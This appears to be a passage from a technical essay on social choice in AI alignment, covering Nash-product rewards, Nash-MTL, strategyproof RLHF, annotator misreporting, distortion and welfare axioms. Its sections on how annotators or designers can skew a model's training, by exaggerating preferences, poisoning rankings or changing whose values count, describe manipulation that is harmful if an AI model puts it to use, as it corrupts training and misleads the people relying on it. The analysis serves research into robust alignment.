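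### Training on a product

In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to maximize a product of the user's welfare, U, and the model's welfare, L. Both depend on the quality and length of the answer. U also depends on how long the user waits while the model reasons, and L on whether the reasoning follows a prescribed method. Although L is called the model's welfare, it measures what the developers want and has nothing to do with whether a model can be well or badly off.

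The reward is √(UL), which ranks outcomes the same way as a Nash product with a fallback of zero for both parties. Zhu and colleagues prefer it to a sum because it is zero if either party gets nothing, and because it gives more credit for helping whichever party is worse off. If U is 0.9 and L is 0.1, the sum is 1 and the reward is 0.3. If both are 0.45, the sum falls to 0.9 but the reward rises to 0.45.

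They set three conditions for the reward:

- It treats the two parties alike.
- It rises whenever one party gains and the other doesn't lose.
- It is zero if either party's welfare is zero.

They argue that √(UL) is the best of a family of formulas ranging from the average to the minimum. But the three conditions alone don't single it out, because the harmonic mean, 2UL/(U + L), belongs to the same family and also satisfies them.

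Before answering, the model writes a table of payoffs for itself and the user, covering vague and detailed questions and three ways to respond: answering directly, asking for clarification, or answering with a follow-up question. According to the main text, the model then looks for the highest geometric mean of the two payoffs, but the training instructions specify the highest sum. The sum is safer because the instructions allow negative payoffs, which can make a product misleading.

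The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on four rewards. They tested these versions on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions, and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The table shows averages over the four tasks.

| Reward used in training | User's welfare | Model's welfare | √(UL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's welfare only | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
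| Model's welfare only | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the two | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| √(UL) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Compared with training on the sum, training on the product made users better off without lowering the model's average welfare. But the product-trained version also achieved a higher sum, 1.29 compared with 1.23, and did so on each of the four tasks. The sum-trained version could hardly have scored lower if it had really maximized the sum, so it must have stopped short of its optimum. The experiment is therefore evidence that the product is easier to train on, at least for this small model, but it provides little evidence of which outcomes the two criteria would select in a thorough search.

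Three people also rated answers from some of the models from 1 to 5. The product-trained version averaged 4.15, and a version trained only to imitate good answers averaged 3.73. The raters did not score the version trained on the sum.

Zhu and colleagues show that a company can change the model's behaviour by editing the payoff table before the model acts on it, for example to suit a new pricing policy. They warn that a company could use this to favour itself over users. They consider the product of the company's and the user's welfare a safeguard, because it approaches zero if the user's welfare does. But maximizing the product still allows smaller losses for the user if the company gains enough, and it doesn't prevent a company from redefining the user's welfare. The method also treats the user as a single party, so unlike MaxMin-RLHF, it doesn't address conflicts between groups of users.

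### Bargaining over each training step

Developers can also use Nash bargaining to decide how a model should change at each step of training. Nash-MTL (multi-task learning) treats the objectives as parties bargaining over the next update, with no update as the fallback. For each objective, the program computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model would improve that objective fastest. The update is a weighted sum of these gradients. The program chooses positive weights so that each objective's weight times its expected gain equals 1, which is the condition for maximizing the product of the gains from a step of a given size. In theory, every sufficiently small step therefore improves every objective.

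In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared Nash-MTL with eight other established methods and one of their own. In their main experiment, they trained language models to solve mathematics problems correctly, show their steps clearly and be concise. An answer counted as concise if it was shorter than the average answer so far in training, so the standard became stricter as answers got shorter.

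Nash-MTL did not reliably prevent objectives from getting worse. On two versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy ended at least 10 percentage points below its peak under Nash-MTL and every other established method except one, which hardly learned anything. Meanwhile, the answers became much shorter. But on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy, clarity and conciseness all improved under Nash-MTL and most of the other methods.

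To check whether unstable training explained the decline in accuracy, Lu and Jiang also trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on each objective separately. Its final accuracy was 0.54 when trained on accuracy alone and 0.36 when trained on an equally weighted sum of all three objectives, so most of the decline came from combining them. Training on conciseness alone led to a corner solution, in which answers shrank to about two tokens (words or parts of words) and none were correct.

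Nash-MTL's guarantee applies to very small steps and exact gradients, whereas real training takes larger steps and estimates gradients from samples. The moving fallback may be another weakness, because the method always measures gains from the current model and doesn't account for an objective's earlier losses. A fixed minimum for accuracy would at least provide a basis for recovering lost accuracy.

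The methods also behaved differently on a test of following instructions, where longer answers counted as more helpful, up to 150 words. Nash-MTL's helpfulness averaged 0.63 across three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.31, while the equally weighted sum averaged 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Another method, smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, concentrates on whichever objective is furthest from its target, much like maximin. It produced one-token answers that were perfectly concise but had a helpfulness of zero. Training had driven the worst-off objective to its minimum, even though maximin would favor almost any longer answer because it would raise the lowest score.

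Lu and Jiang's own method raises an objective's weight when answers that do well on that objective gain too little from the update. In the mathematics experiment, its strongest setting reached a final accuracy of 0.44, compared with 0.36 for the equally weighted sum, but scored lower on conciseness (0.86 versus 0.96). The method worked only when an objective declined gradually. When models summarized news articles, it could not stop the summaries from shrinking to about four tokens and leaving out most of the content.

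### Do people prefer the sum or the product?

Maximizing the product of utilities is supposed to give a fairer compromise than maximizing their sum. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people agree. They asked US adults to imagine a health department considering three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. A proposal might reduce waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or increase life expectancy. Participants had to choose the "best compromise".

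In the main set of scenarios, each group's benefit was 1, 51 or 101. Suppose the proposals are as follows.

| Proposal | Benefits to the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101, 101, 1 | 203 | 10,201 |
| B | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 |
| C | 1, 51, 51 | 103 | 2,601 |

Moore and colleagues used 18 scenarios in which one option had the highest summed utility and another had the highest Nash product. They collected 216 answers under each of four conditions. Some participants saw a bar chart in which the option with the highest sum covered the largest area. Others saw a three-dimensional chart in which the option with the highest product was the box with the largest volume. The rest saw either both charts or only the numbers.

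| What participants saw | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% |
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% |

Random guessing would have led participants to choose each proposal 33% of the time. Participants strongly preferred the product even when the chart emphasized the sum. The preference was weaker among those who saw no chart, but they also seem to have found the task harder. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of them chose it, compared with 64% to 76% of those who saw a chart.

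The wording of the question may have favored the Nash product. People asked for the best compromise may look for a proposal every group could accept, even if they would choose differently when asked which policy does the most good.

These scenarios also can't distinguish the Nash product from leximin. With benefits of 1, 51 and 101, the two rules rank all possible proposals in the same order, because the highest product that includes a 1 (10,201) is lower than the lowest product without one (132,651). Participants may therefore have been protecting the worst-off group without balancing gains as the product does. A second set of scenarios used random benefits between 1 and 101, which can distinguish the two rules, and participants again preferred the product to the sum. Moore and colleagues report that participants also preferred it to maximin. They mention earlier experiments by Bruner in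 which people preferred maximizing the total to maximizing the minimum.

The researchers gave the same scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. GPT-4 favoured the Nash product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But in the main set, when both rules recommended the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it significantly more often than chance only if given a description of the Nash product. It did better on the random scenarios. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models' choices were closer to chance. All of these models are now several generations old.

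The two rules usually agree when the choice is between a few given options. Moore and colleagues found that they disagreed in 17% of the random scenarios, 1.5% of 98,694 cases from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas, and 0.7% of 12,600 cases from a study of self-driving cars. The choice of rule may matter more for an AI that can search for new options, because it may find more extreme ones. In the example of Ann and Ben's 100 units, the sum and the product were much further apart once the AI could consider every split.

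## People who misreport their preferences to an AI

An AI that maximizes a welfare criterion has to learn people's utilities from what they say or do. People who know how it will use this information may get a better result by misleading it. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Maximizing a sum, a minimum or a Nash product is not strategyproof, and the kind of misreport that helps a person depends on which of these the AI maximizes.

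### Exaggeration, feigned misery and feigned hostility

In the table, Ann and Ben again share 100 units of a good. Ann reports her true utility of 2 per unit in every row, and only Ben lies.

| Criterion | Ben's true utility | Ben's units if honest | What Ben claims | Ben's units if he lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 per unit | 0 | 3 per unit | 100 |
| Maximin | 1 per unit | 66.7 | 0.1 per unit | 95.2 |
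| Nash product from (0, 0) | square root of his units | 33.3 | 1 per unit | 50 |

Ben exaggerates how much he gains from each unit if the AI maximizes summed utility. If it uses maximin, he pretends that the good hardly helps him, so the AI keeps giving him more to bring him up to Ann's level. If Ann lies too, the AI gives everything to whoever claims the larger gain per unit when it maximizes the sum, and gives most of the good to whoever claims the smaller gain when it uses maximin.

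Normalization limits the size of such lies but doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the AI rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. Ann rates three options at 1, 0.8 and 0, and Ben rates them at 0.3, 1 and 0. The second option has the highest sum, 1.8. If Ann claims that the second option is worth 0 to her, its sum falls to 1, and the AI chooses the first option, her favourite, which has a sum of 1.3.

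*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can also gain by misreporting their preferences to existing methods of training on several people's preferences. To adapt its example, suppose one answer scores ½ for detail and ½ for warmth, and another scores ¾ for detail and 0 for warmth. Ann cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. An AI that maximizes their summed utility chooses the balanced answer, so Ann gets ½. If she claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the balanced answer appears to be worth nothing to her. The AI then chooses the other answer, and she gets ¾. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if Ben gives detail and warmth equal weight.

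One dishonest annotator can make an AI that maximizes summed utility choose a much worse answer. Suppose nine annotators each gain 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while a tenth gains nothing from A and 0.01 from B. B also contains many semicolons, which nobody cares about. If the tenth annotator claims to love semicolons so much that B is worth 10, the AI chooses B, and the true total falls from 9 to 0.01. Developers could limit how strong a preference anyone can report, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one liar can still do this kind of damage if the honest annotators' preferences are mild compared with the strongest the AI accepts.

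When everyone has a veto, as under the Pareto rule, people can gain by faking hostility. In the example with 20 extra cakes, the fanatic could raise his guaranteed share from 10 cakes to 19 by overstating his hostility. Someone with no hostile feelings could make the same claim.

### Feigned risk tolerance under Nash bargaining

Exaggeration doesn't work under Nash bargaining, because rescaling a person's utilities doesn't change the solution. But the solution does depend on the shape of their utility function, which represents their attitude to risk. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) observe in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that the players' attitudes to risk determine the outcome in Nash's models.

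In the earlier example of a pie, suppose Ann's utility is her share, x, and Ben, who has diminishing returns, has utility √(1 − x). Both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their utilities, x√(1 − x), which is largest when its square, x² − x³, is largest. Setting the derivative, 2x − 3x², to zero gives x = ⅔, so Ben gets a third of the pie. Ben is cautious enough that a guaranteed quarter of the pie is as good to him as a coin toss for all of it. The Nash solution gives him less because he would concede more to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

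If Ben claims that his utility equals his share, the product becomes x(1 − x), which peaks at ½. His share rises from a third to a half, and his true utility from 0.58 to 0.71.

More generally, if Ann claims a utility of xᵃ and Ben claims (1 − x)ᵇ, Ben's share is b/(a + b), so claiming a higher b helps him whatever Ann claims. Crawford and Varian (1979) proved in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* that when two people divide a single good and may claim only constant or diminishing returns, each does best to claim constant returns, whatever the other does. An AI that maximized the Nash product would then divide the good equally regardless of their true attitudes to risk, which is arguably fairer than the division it would choose if they told the truth.

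Ben could end up worse off if he went further and claimed to love risk. If he reported a utility of (1 − x)² and the AI could use lotteries, it would choose a coin toss for the whole pie, because the toss would have a larger product than any division. The toss is worth only 0.5 to him, less than he would get by being honest.

When two people divide several goods, each person's best lie depends on what the other claims. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that if both misreport, they can reach an equilibrium in which each gets roughly what they would buy at market prices if they had equal incomes. This holds for a class of bargaining solutions that includes Nash's.

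If the AI can't check Ben's alternatives, he also has a reason to lie about his fallback, since a better one gets him a larger share.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and lotteries

Changing the formula can't remove the problem in general, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in 1973 and 1975. Their theorem covers rules that choose one winner from people's rankings, where people may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Every strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, meaning that it always chooses one particular person's favourite. The theorem doesn't cover choices between two options, where a majority vote is strategyproof because voting for the option you like less can only help it win.

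Annotators can also manipulate the reward models used in RLHF by misreporting their preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a flexible enough reward model, trained on enough data, ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. Across all pairs, A wins 8 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins none. If the two who prefer B pretend that A is worst, A wins only 6 and B still wins 7. A language model trained to give the highest-scoring response then gives B instead of A.

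Lotteries partly solve this problem. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) considers rules that give each option a probability of winning and proves that every strategyproof one is a random mixture of two simple types. In a unilateral rule, only one person's ranking matters. A duple rule fixes two options in advance and chooses between them, for example by majority vote.

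If the winner must also be Pareto optimal, only mixtures of dictatorships remain, because a rule that chooses between two fixed options might pick one when everyone prefers a third. Random dictatorship, which gives everyone the same chance of being the dictator, appears so often as a strategyproof rule because it treats people equally. Nobody has a reason to lie under it, since Ann does best by naming her true favourite if the lottery picks her, and her answer makes no difference if it doesn't.

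Random dictatorship can give everyone a worse expected result than sharing would. Suppose Ann and Ben each value having all of a good at 1, having none of it at 0, and sharing it at 0.9. A random dictator takes everything, so each expects only 0.5. Gibbard proves that a strategyproof rule that always avoids such inefficient lotteries must have a fixed dictator. Bargaining from a random-dictator baseline can avoid the inefficiency, but people's reports then affect the deal, and someone can gain by pretending to want something terrible.

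### RLHF as a randomly chosen annotator

Gibbard's result assumes that people can have any preferences over the outcomes. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that more rules are strategyproof in their framework, where each query has two options and people's utilities are linear. For example, the AI could settle every query by majority vote. Their Theorem 2 covers any voting rule under which additional support never makes an option less likely to be chosen, provided the AI always follows a unanimous vote.

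Under these rules, people can't exaggerate their preferences, because the AI counts only which option each person prefers. They also can't gain by voting against their own preference on a query, since each vote affects only that query. This second point assumes that welfare adds up across queries. Someone who mainly wanted the answers to two queries to be consistent might have a reason to vote insincerely on one.

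Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe strategyproof rules in terms of menus. Other people's reports, but not Ann's own, determine which model behaviours are on her menu, and the AI deploys the one she likes best. The same must hold for everyone at once, and how to explicitly describe all the rules that achieve this is a long-standing open problem.

Random dictatorship is one of these rules, and developers can build it into a single model. If that model answers with the right probabilities, it has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as training a separate model for each person and drawing one by lot would.

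Ordinary RLHF comes close to this. It fits one set of weights to everyone's choices, until the model's answers deliver as much of each feature, on average, as the annotators' choices do. If the training queries are representative of those the model will face, its overall impact is the same as if it drew one annotator at random for each query and copied that person's choice. (This assumes that the model answers with the fitted probabilities. A model that always gives the higher-scoring answer behaves differently.)

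RLHF is strategyproof if the labels contain no noise, meaning that annotators always choose the option they prefer. If each annotator also has the same share of the labels on every query, RLHF is a random dictatorship.

Real annotators are less consistent, and the usual statistical model assumes that they choose more randomly when they care less. Suppose Ann slightly prefers answer A and would choose it 60% of the time if she answered honestly. By choosing A every time, she makes the AI more likely to give that answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating always benefits the annotator when labels are noisy. Exaggerating more always gains slightly more, so no amount of exaggeration is optimal.

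When people exaggerate their preferences, they remove information about how much they care. Suppose 60 annotators slightly prefer A and choose it 55% of the time, while 40 strongly prefer B and choose A only 5% of the time. If they are all honest, the model gives A 35% of the time. If they all exaggerate as much as possible, by always choosing the option they prefer, it gives A 60% of the time, although the people who prefer B care much more.

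### The price of strategyproofness

Proposition 3 in the same paper shows that, whatever chance a random dictatorship gives each person of deciding, there are preferences for which it achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare. This can happen when a few people care intensely about something and the majority weakly prefers the opposite. For example, suppose 99 people each gain 1 from answer A and one person gains 1,000 from answer B. Always giving B produces a total about 450 higher than a coin toss would. A random dictatorship with equal chances gives A 99% of the time and produces a total about 441 lower than the coin toss.

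In the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined, the loss was limited because such lopsided conflicts were rare. It was smaller where majorities were larger. Even so, a random dictatorship left some annotators in the Community Alignment data worse off than random answers would have.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof form of RLHF can end up with only 1/k of the best possible total utility. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite, which is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and an eleventh option is worth 0.99 to everybody. This compromise has a total of 9.9, but random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and chooses their favourite, gives a total of 1. Voting between two options chosen in advance doesn't help if there are many options, since the compromise will rarely be one of the two. This limit doesn't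 contradict the results on voting query by query, which apply when each query has only two options.

To reduce the loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an approximately strategyproof method. It estimates how much weight each annotator gives to each feature, then takes the median weight for each. If three people's weights for a feature are 1, 3 and 8, the median is 3. If the last person claims 800 instead, the median stays at 3, while the average rises from 4 to 268. To allow for errors in the estimates, the method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

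The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons each annotator makes. But this guarantee holds only if the AI can adjust each feature independently. It would not cover a choice between detail and brevity, because more of one means less of the other.

The method also approaches the highest total welfare as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow, according to a proof that assumes the median is close to the average. This assumption is reasonable if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not if a few people care intensely. If 99 people give a feature a weight of −0.01 and one gives it a weight of 10, the median is negative and the average is positive. The method then goes against the preference of the person with the most at stake, much as a random dictatorship would.

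Payments can make maximizing a sum strategyproof without this loss. The AI could charge each person for the utility that everyone else loses because of their report. When Ann and Ben report honestly, Ann gets all 100 units and pays 100, which is what Ben would have gained from them. If Ben claimed to gain 3 per unit, he would get the units but pay 200 for something worth only 100 to him. This works only if both value money equally. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several attempts to apply such payments to RLHF, but say they are often impractical.

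### Welfare lost when everyone is honest

An AI can misjudge how much people care even when they answer honestly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study honest users who compare pairs of responses. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 5 means that users may get only a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

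In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β measures how consistently users choose the response they value more. Suppose β is 10. About 4.8% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. When A is compared with another response, the small group almost always chooses A, and the majority chooses the other response 52.5% of the time. These tendencies cancel out, so users split evenly on every pair of responses. A's average utility is five times that of any other response, but the pooled comparisons don't distinguish it from the others.

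This happens because a strong preference can't make someone choose A more than 100% of the time. Users in the small group care 100 times as much as the others, but each affects the result only 20 times as much.

The table shows how the worst-case distortion depends on β for large β. DPO (direct preference optimization) is a popular alternative to RLHF that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

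| Method | Model can change freely | Model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least β/2 | at least β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least β, at most of order β² | grows at least exponentially with β |

Nash learning from human feedback is named after the Nash equilibrium and is unrelated to the Nash product. It looks for a model whose answers would win, on average, at least half of comparisons against those of any other permitted model. Its exact bound is (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), and no method can improve on this when each user makes one comparison. If users make several, a method that looks for patterns in each user's answers might do better.

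RLHF does much worse when the new model must stay close to the original, because the reward model may be least accurate on the outputs the new model can give. Suppose β is 10 and almost everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but two people in 10,000 value B at 1 and the others at 0. If nearly all the training comparisons involve C, B gets a higher reward than A, because those two people make B beat C slightly more often than A does. If the original model almost never gives C, and the new one must stay too close to it to change that, RLHF chooses B over A, although A's average utility is about 500 times as high.

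Under these bounds, exaggeration also increases the worst-case distortion, because users who exaggerate look more decisive, which raises β. As labels become noiseless, RLHF becomes strategyproof in Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework, but the distortion grows without limit.

### Changing whose values count

An AI that could work out people's true preferences, as coherent extrapolated volition requires, would make lying pointless. But people could still influence which preferences it finds. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) points out that research on manipulation has focused on tactical voting, and describes several other methods.

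An AI's designers decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They could include only their allies, ask loaded questions or group people in a way that resembles gerrymandering. They could also compare several ethically defensible designs and pick whichever produces the result they want. Outsiders could hack the system, kill their rivals or force them to assimilate. If the AI counts the values of other AIs, someone could mass-produce AIs that share their own values.

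In one of Baum's examples, one country invests in AI and another in weapons. The first builds a powerful AI that follows the combined values of everyone alive. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI adopts the values of the survivors. Baum expects laws against murder to limit such attacks, but worries that a very powerful AI could tempt a state to try one. The state might also misjudge the consequences, as countries did when they considered nuclear war before anyone had discovered nuclear winter.

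Strategyproof rules don't prevent people from gaining influence by changing who is counted, because they only protect against false reports from a given set of people. Under a random dictatorship with 100 people, Ann has a 1% chance of deciding. If she kills 50 of the others, her chance doubles. If she instead makes 900 copies of herself and the AI counts them all, there is about a 90% chance that she or one of her copies will decide.

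Designers could count only people who were alive on a fixed date. This would remove the incentive for later killings and copying, but it would not correct for earlier ones. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples' values would carry more weight today if genocide had not reduced their numbers. Some influences on people's values, such as education and open debate, are not objectionable. Baum argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good influences from bad ones. They can't derive it from society's combined values, because those values depend on which influences the designers allow.

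## Which axioms rule out which failures

Social choice theorists compare rules by axioms, which are general conditions, such as strategyproofness, that a rule either satisfies or violates. An axiom can exclude a failure for every population and every set of options, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody thought of. But axioms that exclude different failures often contradict each other. Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known result of this kind in 1951.

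### What an AI may compare between people

Arrow studied rules that turn people's rankings of several options into one collective ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, he proved that if there are at least two people and three options, no rule satisfies five plausible conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and contains no cycles.
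- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- Nobody is a dictator.

Majority voting can produce cycles. If a third of people rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Borda count avoids cycles but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

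Arrow believed that comparisons of utility between people are meaningless. Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that rankings alone carry too little information for good social decisions. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, point out that the theorem assumes, often implicitly, that people's utilities are not comparable.

Replacing rankings with utilities does not by itself avoid Arrow's theorem. Suppose Ann gains 2 and Ben loses 1 if the AI chooses A instead of B. If their units are not comparable, the AI can multiply all of Ben's utilities by 10 without changing the preferences they represent, and his loss becomes 10. Independence prevents the AI from using a third option to set a common scale, so it can use only the fact that Ann prefers A and Ben prefers B.

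For rules that treat everyone alike and satisfy Arrow's other conditions, Berdoz and Wattenhofer list the criteria that become possible as more comparisons of welfare become meaningful.

| What the AI can compare between people | Possible criteria |
|---|---|
| Nothing | none |
| Gains and losses | sum |
| Levels of welfare | minimum or maximum |
| Both | sum, minimum or maximum |
| Both, with a meaningful zero | all of these, the product, and other power means |

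Adding 10 to all of Ann's utilities doesn't change how the sum ranks outcomes, but it can change who is worst off, and so how maximin ranks them. Taking the square root of everyone's utilities can change the sum's ranking but not maximin's. For example, the outcome (5, 4) has a higher minimum than (9, 1) both before and after taking square roots, but the sum favours (9, 1) before, by 10 to 9, and (5, 4) after, by 4.24 to 4.

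Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, warns that comparability solves only part of the problem. Even if an AI can compare both levels and differences, its rule must ignore many facts about distribution. In the fourth row of the table, for example, the rule can use the total or one extreme, but not a compromise between them.

The Nash product doesn't compare people's utility levels or differences, but it violates Arrow's independence condition. It measures each person's gain from the disagreement point, so its ranking of two options depends on a third, which the condition forbids. Suppose Ann and Ben are splitting 100 units. When both have a fallback of zero, giving Ann 50 units has a higher product than giving her 30 (5,000 against 4,200). If Ben's fallback rises to 40 units, giving her 30 has the higher product (1,800 against 1,000), even though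 neither person's preference between the two splits has changed.

### Nash's axioms and two alternatives

Nash showed that his product is the only bargaining solution with four properties:

- The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- If the feasible set and the fallback are symmetric, both people get the same.
- Changing the zero or the unit of one person's utility does not change the outcome.
- If some outcomes become unavailable but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

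The last property is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from Arrow's condition of the same name. It concerns removing options while the fallback stays fixed.

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery giving it a small probability, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have a larger product than (1, 1). Now suppose every pair of non-negative utilities adding up to at most 2 were available. This larger set is symmetric, so the first two axioms select (1, 1). Removing the outcomes that are not actually available leaves (1, 1) in place, so by the last axiom it is still the choice.

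Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected in 1975 that under Nash's rule, better options can make someone worse off. Suppose an AI has three plans, with utilities of (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75) for Ann and Ben, and can also use lotteries over them. If both have a fallback utility of zero, an AI maximizing the Nash product chooses (75, 75). If it then discovers a plan worth (100, 70), it switches to that plan. Ben loses 5, even though for any utility Ann might get, the most Ben could get has stayed the same or risen.

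The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution replaces Nash's independence axiom with monotonicity, which prevents such losses. It gives both people the same fraction of their maximum possible gain. In the example, each could gain up to 100. Before the discovery, each gets 75. Afterwards, the AI uses the new plan with 77% probability and Ben's favourite plan otherwise, which gives each about 77.

Under this solution, however, options nobody receives can affect the result. In the split of 100 units, Ann could gain up to 200 and Ben up to 100, so each gets 50 units. If designers then forbid the AI to give Ann more than 60 units, her largest possible gain falls to 120, and her share drops to 37.5 units. Maximizing the Nash product would still give her 50. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) argues that weakening the independence axiom makes sense if a solution is meant to reflect bargaining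 power, but that criticism of the axiom fails if the welfare function is given in advance. By that argument, Nash's axiom suits an AI with a fixed criterion better than one that imitates negotiations.

Kalai's egalitarian solution (1977) satisfies monotonicity and independence but not scale invariance. It equalizes people's gains over their fallbacks. If Ann and Ben split 100 units, Ann gets 2 utility per unit and Ben gets 1. With a fallback of 40 utility for Ben and none for Ann, the solution gives her 20 units and him 80, so each gains 40 utility. Ordinary maximin, which ignores the fallback, would give her 33.3 units.

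Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare the properties of these solutions.

| Property | Nash product | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Treats people alike | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Unaffected by rescaling one person | yes | yes | no | no |
| Unaffected by removing unchosen options | yes | no | yes | yes |
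| Better options never hurt anyone | no | yes | yes | no |

Maximizing summed utility fails the last test badly. If Ann's utility from each unit rises from 0.9 to 1.1 while Ben's stays at 1, every split is at least as good for both of them as before, yet the AI now gives all the units to Ann instead of Ben.

Since no column contains only "yes", two developers could reasonably choose different criteria, and their AIs might then fail to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues give the example of two AIs that get nothing unless they agree on an outcome, with (4, 1) and (2, 2) as the options. The first option has the higher sum, the second is the egalitarian solution, and a coin toss between them has the highest Nash product, 4.5.

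They also trained pairs of agents to collect coins in a simulated grid, where the two had to cooperate to do well. Pairs scored 0.82 when both agents maximized the sum and 0.95 when both used an objective with a penalty for inequality. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which role. When both agents could switch between the two criteria, the score was 0.91. But agents that adapt to more of their partners' criteria also become easier to exploit.

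### The family from sum to minimum

The sum, the product and the minimum all belong to one family of criteria. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, derives it for positive utilities and criteria that change smoothly with them. Raising one person's utility must be an improvement if the others keep theirs, and the criterion must ignore people's names. He adds three further axioms:

- If someone has the same utility in two outcomes, that utility does not affect the choice between them.
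- Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number changes nothing.
- Moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one is never bad if it narrows the gap and keeps the total the same.

These axioms leave only the power criteria from the discussion of maximin, with a power p of at most 1. They run from the sum at p = 1 through the Nash product at p = 0 (as a sum of logarithms) to leximin as p approaches minus infinity. The last axiom excludes powers above 1, which favour inequality. With p = 2, for example, utilities of 10 and 0 score 10² + 0² = 100, while utilities of 5 and 5 score only 5² + 5² = 50.

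When Ann and Ben have linear utilities, every p below 1 avoids a corner. Ann gets all 100 units at p = 1, 99.8 at 0.9, 66.7 at 0.5, 50 at 0 and 41.4 at −1. As p falls toward −∞, her share approaches 33.3, which is what she gets under maximin. An axiom that excludes exact corners therefore doesn't guarantee Ben a reasonable share, since he gets only 0.2 units at p = 0.9.

For p below 1, the result also depends on where zero utility is set. For the product, Kaneko and Nakamura proposed measuring everyone's gains from a state that all consider among the worst imaginable in *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979). Holding this state fixed, they derived the product from axioms similar to Arrow's.

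The split then depends heavily on how bad that state is. If Ann and Ben would both have a utility of −100 in it, the product gives Ann 75 of the 100 units instead of 50. At −200 she gets all of them. The units at stake are small compared with both people's gains over the worst state, and for small changes the product behaves much like a weighted sum. An AI that can imagine terrible outcomes could thus turn the Nash product back into a rule with corner solutions. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is more stable. It gives Ann 60 units when the worst state is at −200, and never more than two thirds of the good however bad that state is.

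The product has the opposite problem when someone is close to the worst state. Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objects that a barely perceptible change for such a person can outweigh enormous changes for others. For example, if Ben is 0.001 above the worst state, raising him to 0.002 doubles the product. The AI would do this even if it reduced Ann's gain from 100 to 51.

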